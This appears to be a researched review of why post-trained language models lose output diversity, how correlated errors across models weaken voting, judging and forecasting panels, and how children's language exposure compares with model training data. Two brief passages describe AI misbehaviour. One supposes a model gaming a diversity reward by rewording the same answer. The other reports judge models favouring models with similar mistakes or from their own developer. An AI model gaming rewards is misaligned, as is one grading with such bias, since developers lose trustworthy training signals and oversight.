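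Much of the variety disappears even earlier, when the model is trained on example answers, before it is trained on raters' preferences. Zhang and colleagues tracked this in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy continue a poem and measured the average distance between its answers, as a percentage. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after training on examples, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About seven tenths of the fall came before preference training, so raters' preference for familiar answers can't be the main cause in this case.

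The examples a model learns from affect how much variety it loses at each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, across 15 tasks. One version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, and it lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety at that stage. The other learned from a broader mix of sources and lost 38% at the same stage, but preference training then removed another 23%. The two versions ended with similar amounts of the original variety, 38% and 34%.

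The pattern differs in other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved variety but preference training destroyed it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a cliché about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

The chat format may add to the problem. Chatbots use a fixed template of hidden markers to show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that these markers alone restrict the range of answers, even at a high temperature.

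Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied by flattening the probabilities, but this may not be enough when one option is far more likely than the rest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models should choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of the calls produced the same option, and in some cases its score z was more than 14 points above the next. A gap of 14 makes the top option over a million times as likely as the next at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2. The grammar may suffer long before the temperature is high enough to make the answers varied. The same models could correctly describe the even distribution that they failed to follow.

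### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which uses this ability to describe a distribution. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas a typical list of five contains different jokes. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below, say, 10%, which pushes the model towards less common ones.

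Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, collecting 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. For one story prompt beginning "Without a goodbye", three direct requests each produced a story about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the model wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe and a disc jockey who collapses at work.

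The effect on quality was mixed but small. A language model judged the poems and scored the basic method about the same as other ways of prompting. Across tasks, asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models. Versions that let the model reason first, or spread the request over several turns, avoided this and improved quality in larger models. Tests of factual accuracy and safety showed no loss.

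People who compared pairs of texts also found more variety, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their ratings help to separate the effect of asking for probabilities from the effect of asking for a list:

| | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

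Asking for a list produced nearly all the benefit for jokes, while adding probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no benefit from adding probabilities. When GPT-4o gave 50 answers, it covered 90% of the possibilities if simply asked for all the answers, and 84% if also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model went from 89% to 90% when probabilities were added. So someone who wants ten product names may do just as well with an ordinary list.

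The most informative result comes from Tulu 3. After preference training, the model retained 23.8% of the pretrained model's variety on poems with direct prompting and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The prompt therefore restored more than half of the lost variety without changing the weights. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. They tried switching off the model's written reasoning, which left the variety of its answers unchanged, but that is quite different from prompting the model for a list.

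A third of the variety was still missing, though, and the figure covers only one family of models and one task. The test also used only thirty poems per prompt, too few to show whether the method would help in a search for thousands of ideas. Si and colleagues had already put the earlier titles in the prompt and asked for something new, and their model still ran out of new ideas at about 200.

Prompting can also fail if training has gone too far. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of a question of values, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models did this easily at first, but with more training they increasingly picked the favoured answer whatever the instruction, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed the other view. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability.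 Real chatbots learn from many goals at once, so the experiment exaggerates the pressure on any single view, but it explains why a prompt might work on one model and fail on another.

### Training for variety

Developers can also change the training. The simplest way is to train on many different human answers to each question. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using four small chat models and people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question matched, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. Three of the four models started with a typical ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, which means they repeated answers too often. With enough human data, all four ratios moved close to 1.

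On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, with ratios as low as 0.74, and training reduced their variety towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in repetition must shrink to zero as a model approaches the human distribution. These results are evidence against the view that language models are repetitive by nature. But their method copies the answers people give rather than looking for the best ones. They also note that no amount of preference data removes the loss of variety that preference training causes.

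Dierking and colleagues keep the reward but also train the model to stay close to a mix of viewpoints that the developer chooses, such as an even split between two. In their experiments, the reward rose on one question of values while the mix of views on another moved towards its target. This suits questions with a few known sides, but nobody can list in advance the possibilities for a short story or a research idea.

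For such open tasks, developers can give extra reward to answers that differ from the others in the same batch. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MODA, a method that aims for high-quality answers that do not repeat each other. The difference between answers is hard to measure. According to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), existing methods for mathematical reasoning use an answer's probability, the distance between embeddings, or the number of tokens two answers share. A model can reduce at least the number of shared tokens by rewording the same solution, so it may earn the extra reward without producing a second idea.

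Training a model on the results of its research ideas can make those ideas less varied. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and reports the results. The researchers used those results as the reward to train a model, Qwen3-30B. When the task was to train a small language model faster, 51 of Qwen3-30B's first 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 were. The average result improved, because the two changes were easy to carry out and a failed run scored zero, but the best result did not. A penalty for similar ideas brought no clear gain in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped that run early.

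The researchers had more success when they did not change the model's weights. In evolutionary search, a model proposes a batch of ideas, receives the results of testing them, and then writes both variations on the best ones and new ideas. On a task about training a model to do mathematics, ten rounds of this raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On the speed task, it cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes. Of three leading models from 2025, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. This kind of search needs only one excellent idea and can tolerate a thousand repeats if testing takes little time and compute, which is one reason why models that often repeat themselves could still make the mathematical discoveries of 2026.

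### How much comes from the recipe

Olmo 3 allows a fairly direct test because its developers also trained some versions only on rewards, mostly for results that a computer can check, without the usual example answers and preferences. These versions kept 93% of the pretrained model's variety on average, compared with 34% and 38% for the versions with the full post-training recipe. Together with the poems from Tulu 3, this indicates that post-training is the main cause of repetition in open models.

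The more varied versions performed worse. On school mathematics problems, the versions that skipped the recipe got 50 to 61% right at the first attempt, while the fully trained ones got 80 and 93%. In creative writing, the fully trained models' stories were 63% less varied than the pretrained model's, but an automatic judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. The versions that kept nearly all the variety wrote stories no better than the pretrained model's.

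Some of the lost variety was also of no use, because a pretrained model gives many different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the loss remained among correct answers alone. The share was less than 10% on one set of programming problems, about 60% on mathematics, and 83% on following precise instructions. No such calculation exists for stories or research proposals, which nobody can mark as simply wrong, but repetition does the most harm in these tasks.

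It is still uncertain how much of the repetition in research ideas comes from the prompting setup and how much from the model. Si and colleagues gave a single tuned model the same six examples every time, along with papers from the same short list, and some of the 3,800 duplicates must be due to that. They did not run a pretrained model for comparison. In Deng and colleagues' work on product ideas, varied personas took a recent OpenAI model from near-total repetition to above the human level of diversity, which suggests that prompting accounts for much of the repetition. Most of the repetition users see probably comes from post-training and uniform prompts. A smaller part, which prompting has not yet removed, probably comes from the pretrained model.

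Repetition also makes it less useful to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. On the school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for the pretrained Olmo model and by 0.4 for the fully trained reasoning version. Much of that gap exists because the trained model was already right 93% of the time. But on a set of algebra problems that two versions each got right about 49% of the time, voting added 15 points for the version with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception.

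## When different models make the same mistakes

As the TruthfulQA results suggest, voting over many answers from one model cannot correct a misconception that most of those answers repeat. Asking several different models is a better safeguard only to the extent that their errors differ. A majority vote among three doctors corrects their mistakes if each misreads a different X-ray, but not if all three misread the same one.

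*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simple mathematical description of correlated errors, in which each model's error has a shared part and a private part:

error_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is the same for every model, ξ_j is specific to model j, and both are random with variance 1. The correlation between any two models' errors is then ρ. Averaging the answers of n models largely cancels the ξ_j terms but leaves U, so the variance of the average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. For m independent judges of the same quality, that variance would be 1/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the earlier formula for the effective number of independent opinions, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

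A million copies with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten. Adding more copies can never raise this number above 1/ρ, and most of the benefit comes early. At ρ = 0.1, the first ten copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges.

The formula assumes equal quality, equal correlations and a plain average of the judges' answers. It leaves out any error that is the same on every question. For example, if all the models overestimate every probability by ten points, their average will too. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes on right and wrong answers.

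Failed attempts do no harm in a search where one success is enough and somebody can recognise it. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and a computer checks the result, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. Shared blind spots still limit a search, because extra copies of a model don't help with a problem that none of them can solve. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) concludes from experiments with parallel agents that they add speed, but that their gains on harder problems level off quickly.

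*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which is the most that a search through their answers could achieve. However, if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time. A lawyer with no way to check the answers also could not tell which one was right.

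### Counting shared mistakes

The largest count is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the paper counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

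Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people choose them too. The study has no human answers for comparison. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count of shared errors, since two models that both give the true answer will appear to have made the same mistake.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate. In the researchers' statistical model of Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five percentage points.

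Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. When each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, κ was higher for more accurate models on both sets of questions.

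Nobody has established why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is weak support for the idea that good models fail only on hard questions with a tempting wrong answer. The trend was stronger in models that had been post-trained to follow instructions, and Mamba, a quite different network design, seemed to show it too. Shared training data is probably a large part of the explanation, since developers train on much of the same public text, which would give their models the same gaps and misconceptions. Neither study could isolate this effect.

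*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation (working out a rough figure for an unfamiliar quantity). Each model's repeated answers scattered independently around its own average. Pooling them removes the scatter but leaves the model's average error on the question, which other models largely share. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme cases. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than the rest.

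### Models that grade other models

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model judges another's work, a practice that is increasingly common among developers. If the judging model makes the same mistake, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from their own company.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a large Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The bias extended to models from other companies. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations between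 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The effect was larger for small judges.

### Panels of people and panels of models

People's errors are correlated too, so the useful comparison is between the correlation among models and the correlation among people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) makes this comparison using three sets of 1,000 questions about short texts, with about 100 human answers to each question. Two sets (MNLI and SNLI) ask whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third (AlphaNLI) asks which of two hypotheses is better. The most common human answer counted as correct. Nine models from seven developers answered the same questions, and Kohli estimated the correlation among people's errors by drawing ten human answers at random for each question.

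| Question set | Effective number, nine models | Effective number, ten people | Accuracy of the models' vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

With these numbers, the formula implies a correlation of 0.33 to 0.39 between models and 0.08 to 0.16 between people. Even when all nine models gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9% of the time.

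The comparison is biased towards people in two ways. The crowd that supplied the human panels also decided which answers were correct, and careless slips lower the correlation between people just as real differences in thinking do, so a panel can have a high effective number without being accurate. Even so, the gap is wide enough that people probably have an advantage here.

The way researchers measure correlation can also exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, with a correlation of about 0.52. But that correlation is between the models' answers rather than their errors, so five models that were always right would count as one because they always agreed.

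### Crowds of forecasters

In forecasting, people and models answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so neither decides what counts as correct. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For people, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research, so even a very large crowd would be worth only three to ten independent people.

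The two figures are not really comparable. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing about the events and answer 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from how unpredictable the events were, and a human figure calculated the same way on the same questions might also be high.

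The shared bias is more convincing because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of their biases may come from people. Before ChatGPT's release, the human crowd's errors by topic closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). A bigger crowd does not remove systematic bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which collective forecasts were mostly accurate about how often events happen, but systematically biased in some important areas.

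Human crowds used to be clearly better at forecasting than language models. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated test, expert forecasters beat the best language model. Metaculus has since run tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores. The bots lost by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points per question in the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, then by 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Four professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer's individual ranking.

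ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically level with them. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people had kept their lead longest. In April, the superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

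Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from that baseline becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Another problem is that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. That price is already a pooled judgement, so a system can score well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that by 11 August none of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had beaten the market price by a statistically reliable margin.

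The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of parity because the Pros forecast at the same time as the bots. They are consistent with Alexander's view in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Alexander's open questions include conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

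In the spring tournament, nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot, according to Metaculus, yet the two teams finished almost level. The bots therefore seem to have gained more from pooling their forecasts than the Pros did, which also casts doubt on the idea that a team of bots is worth little more than one bot. The bots may have made fairly different mistakes, since their builders used different models, search tools and prompts. Or the Pros may have had little left to gain because they were already close to the best possible score. Measuring how correlated the errors were within each team would help show which explanation is right.

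### Attempts to make the errors less alike

The simplest remedies have done little to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answer options and raised the temperature, but the panel's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. It fell to 1.94 when the models were asked to reason in writing before answering. A panel made up of the best model from each of the seven developers had an effective number of 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

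In some data, models that were trained differently share fewer mistakes. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy pick the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a developer and a basic design, and 40% if they share neither. The lower rate is still three times the rate for random choice. On Helm, having different developers made a difference of only two percentage points.

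Giving each agent a different role and different information is a popular idea, but there is little evidence so far that it helps. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared the forecasts of five agents that had different roles and contexts with those of five identical agents. The varied team won on 9 of the 14 nights. But a constant forecast did as well as either team, so the test could not show that variety added any skill.

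Pooling bots built by different people helped somewhat in the spring tournament. The best single bot scored 4.5 points below the Pro team, while Metaculus's teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots finished 12.1 points behind the Pros. Metaculus added bots in order of skill, so the decline probably came more from weak bots than from shared mistakes.

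Adding variety for its own sake may not help either. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Funk, 2026) studied pooled COVID-19 forecasts from European research teams, whose models were not chatbots. Including more models improved the forecasts, but more diverse sets had no clear advantage.

By the formula, halving the correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise its effective number from 2.2 to 3.5. Kohli suggests that specialised training, different model designs and panels that include people could lower the correlation. A mixed panel would gain most where people's mistakes differ from the models'. The resemblance Spiro found suggests that this will vary by topic.

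## Children, language models and the number of words each needs

People are often said to learn from far less data than language models, and the usual evidence is a count of words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, put a rough upper bound on the speech a child hears at a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of 5 and a little over 200 million by 20. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year, so a well-read 20-year-old may have reached 400 million. In homes with little talk, a child hears closer to 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of 5 and, without any reading, about 30 million by 20.

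In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a similar estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

At three quarters of a word per token, that is 280 million tokens. The essay's figure of about 200 million tokens treats words and tokens as the same thing, but the difference hardly matters here. Its hourly rate equals 960,000 words a month, almost exactly Frank's upper bound for speech, so the essay's average person grew up hearing a lot of speech.

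According to the essay, the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the gap between them and humans is "close to a million fold". A ratio of one million would require about 200 trillion tokens. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, which gives a ratio of about 120,000. The table shows how the ratio changes with the person and the model.

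| Person | Words heard and read | Ratio for 33 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 62,000 | 190,000 |
| 18-year-old at 2,000 words an hour | 210 million | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| 5-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 410,000 | 1.3 million |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | 830,000 | 2.5 million |
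| 5-year-old who hears little | 6 million | 4.1 million | 13 million |

The choice of person matters more than the choice of model, and it also explains why published figures differ so much. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take about two million years at that monthly rate.

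The gap has also grown. In 2023 Frank estimated it at a factor of between a thousand and a hundred thousand, based on models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 66 times as many tokens, while children hear about as much as before. Developers used more data because they had more text and more chips, and because extra data kept improving the results, so the larger gap doesn't mean that models have become worse learners.

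None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. A model trained on 25 trillion words can discuss tax law and organic chemistry and write programs, which few 18-year-olds can do. The ratios don't show how many of those words it needed just to match a teenager's English.

### BabyLM: training on a child's ration of words

A fairer test is to give a model about as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM competition. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules, which limit the training text to 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. Entrants can choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. Its larger version has about 28 million words of conversation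 with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Wikipedia in simple English. The rest is mostly adult dialogue.

The training text in the BabyLM challenge only loosely matches what a child hears. In the challenge's first year, just 39% of it was suited to children, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-suited text in 45 languages. The larger limit, 100 million words, is also generous. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children handle grammar much like adults by the age of 5, after hearing about 50 million words.

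For the first two years, entrants could train on the same text as often as they liked. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computing tended to score higher, and the organisers thought it implausible that a child hears everything hundreds of times. They now cap total exposure at 100 million words for Strict-Small and a billion for Strict, usually ten passes through the training text. They don't limit computing itself, partly because a child's brain may well do more than any entry. Entrants can have a second model write training text or grade the first model's output, but any text it writes counts towards the limit.

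The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Scores rose quickly at first and then stalled. A 2021 model trained on 10 million words scored 73%. With the same amount of text, the 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 80% and the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81%. GPT-BERT reached 86% with 100 million words, and Bazin and colleagues found no higher score among the models they reviewed, which included the main 2025 winners. The 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks was a model that fills in hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that its developers changed the pattern of hidden words as training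 went on.

Individual people score roughly 90% on BLiMP and their pooled judgement scores 96%, based on 20 paid adults who each judged 335 pairs. The best model comes within a few points of a typical adult, but only after training on twice as many words as a 5-year-old has heard. Its training also provides the words on both sides of a gap, which is help that no child gets. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that predicts the next word as chatbots do, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

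GPT-BERT gained five points when trained on ten times as much text. If the next tenfold increase added as much, the model would match an individual adult at somewhat under a billion words, ten to twenty times what a 5-year-old has heard. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that for basic grammar the gap between children and models is far smaller than the ratio of 120,000 implies.

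For rarer constructions, extra text has not helped so far. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Children learn this rule, although most of the sentences they hear also fit a simpler one, which is to move whichever "is" comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models do barely better than chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Other networks trained only on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the correct rule. On a broader test of constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, GPT-2 scored 65% with 10 million words.

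The 2026 results show other weaknesses. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* gives the public Strict-Small rankings as of 8 September, seven weeks before the workshop. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system from Zhejiang University, planned and ran the experiments behind the leading model, which averaged 42.25 across nine measures. The best model from another team averaged 41.80. The separate scores are more useful than the average, which is hard to interpret because two of the measures assess how closely models resemble human readers and children and tend to produce low numbers. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten listed models scored between 36% and 41%, when guessing would give 37.5%. When an object was moved in a story, the models correctly identified its final location only 17 to 29% of the time.

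Their BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%, lower than in 2023 and 2024. The cap on repeated reading is one likely reason. The organisers have also updated the testing software, and grammar is only a small part of the overall average used for the rankings, so the drop doesn't show that training methods got worse.

BLiMP does not test whether a model can produce sentences. Frank told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator" (Wilkins 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). Choshen and colleagues add that models of this size rarely develop in-context learning. A child who has heard far fewer words than a BabyLM model is trained on can learn a new board game at school.

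### Learning from recordings of real children

BabyLM models learn from text that people selected, but several teams have instead recorded what particular children saw and heard. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. If Sam was awake for twelve hours a day, the video covers about 1% of his waking time in those months. The model learned to match still frames from the video with transcripts of the speech.

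Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that when the model was shown four images and asked which contained, say, a ball, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model also recognised many objects in pictures that did not come from Sam's videos. However, it learned only tens of words, all of them names for visible things. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand", and Science News' *How do babies learn words?* explains that most of the images with hands came from the beach. Science News adds that verbs might also be hard for such a model, since the camera showed only a shaking picture when Sam ran. The model also had an advantage over Sam, because the transcripts had already divided the speech into words.

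In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) had much denser recordings and started from sound. They put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of each child's first 1,000 days. For eight of the children, they have transcribed the speech near the child, which came to 6 to 27 million words per child. These totals fall within Frank's bounds for that age.

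The researchers trained a separate network on the speech each child heard, in the order the child heard it. Each network began with random weights and no list of sounds or words. One part learned to divide the audio into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. Once the network could reliably predict a whole sequence of units, the program added that sequence to a dictionary. At the end of each simulated day, the researchers retrained the network on some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, to imitate the replay that may strengthen memories during sleep.

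The networks learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew along much the same curves as the children's, which caregivers had reported every month on a standard checklist. This result is stronger than Sam's in the number of words learned, but weaker in what was learned about them. The networks learned a word only as a predictable sequence of sounds. Without pictures, they had no way to connect "ball" with a ball, whereas the checklist covers the words a child understands or says.

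Raviv and colleagues also made the sound easier than what a baby hears by replacing the noisy recordings with clean speech that a computer generated from the transcripts. The match with individual children is less impressive than it looks, because two numbers are enough to describe each child's curve, and three settings of the network, including its learning rate and the amount of replay, account for the differences between children.

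The network did not learn at the same pace without the replay, which is a problem for the word counts. If children also go over what they have heard, a count of the words they hear understates how much practice they get. The BabyLM organisers once gave a similar reason for allowing unlimited repetition. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offered no evidence for it. Reading an entire text collection ten times in random order is certainly not much like a child remembering the previous day.

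### Whether evolution did the pretraining

One objection to these comparisons is that they leave out evolution. A new network begins with random weights, while a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, a child's 50 million words are more like a short final stage of training, and it makes no sense to compare them with the trillions in a model's training data.

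Babies do seem to start with some knowledge. Frank cites researchers who think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, people who act on purpose, and events. "Humans are intelligent from the start," Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies learning at MIT, says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He thinks people start out intelligent about simple things and build on that, whereas an AI system can start very dumb and become very smart.

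Dwarkesh Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. The essay gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it fits into 0.75, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits to record. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up more than a thousand times as much space. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even if every letter of the genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 connections.

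The reply works against the literal version of the objection, in which evolution supplies the equivalent of trained weights, but it doesn't rule out a looser version in which evolution supplies something like the training program. A language model's training program is also tiny compared with the weights it produces, and a good one can greatly reduce the data needed. The genome could hold a general wiring plan, a rule for how connections change, and drives such as curiosity. The essay accepts something close to this, suggesting that evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue.

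On that account, evolution explains the human advantage but doesn't remove it. An employer who hires a quick learner benefits from the genome however long it took to evolve. The origin matters more for predicting how long the advantage will last. If it comes from a compact learning rule, researchers might discover the rule and give it to every model at once. If it comes mostly from the brain's enormous number of connections, how long it lasts depends on how much data larger models would save. The essay also points out that evolution alone can't easily explain why models still need so many examples for each new skill after pretraining.

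The linguist Noam Chomsky made an older version of this argument about language. He argued that the sentences children hear fit countless possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Some researchers now say that language models refute this, because they learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models master grammar only after reading far more than a child hears. When trained on only as much language as a child hears, models do worst on the constructions that Chomsky's followers consider decisive. One would expect the same result from a learner that is slower in general, and Bazin and colleagues do not treat it as proof that people have an inborn grammar.

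### Sight, sound and touch

The word counts also leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches apart from language. A toddler who hears "cup" while holding one can also see its shape and contents and feel its weight. Frank lists this extra input as a second possible explanation for the gap.

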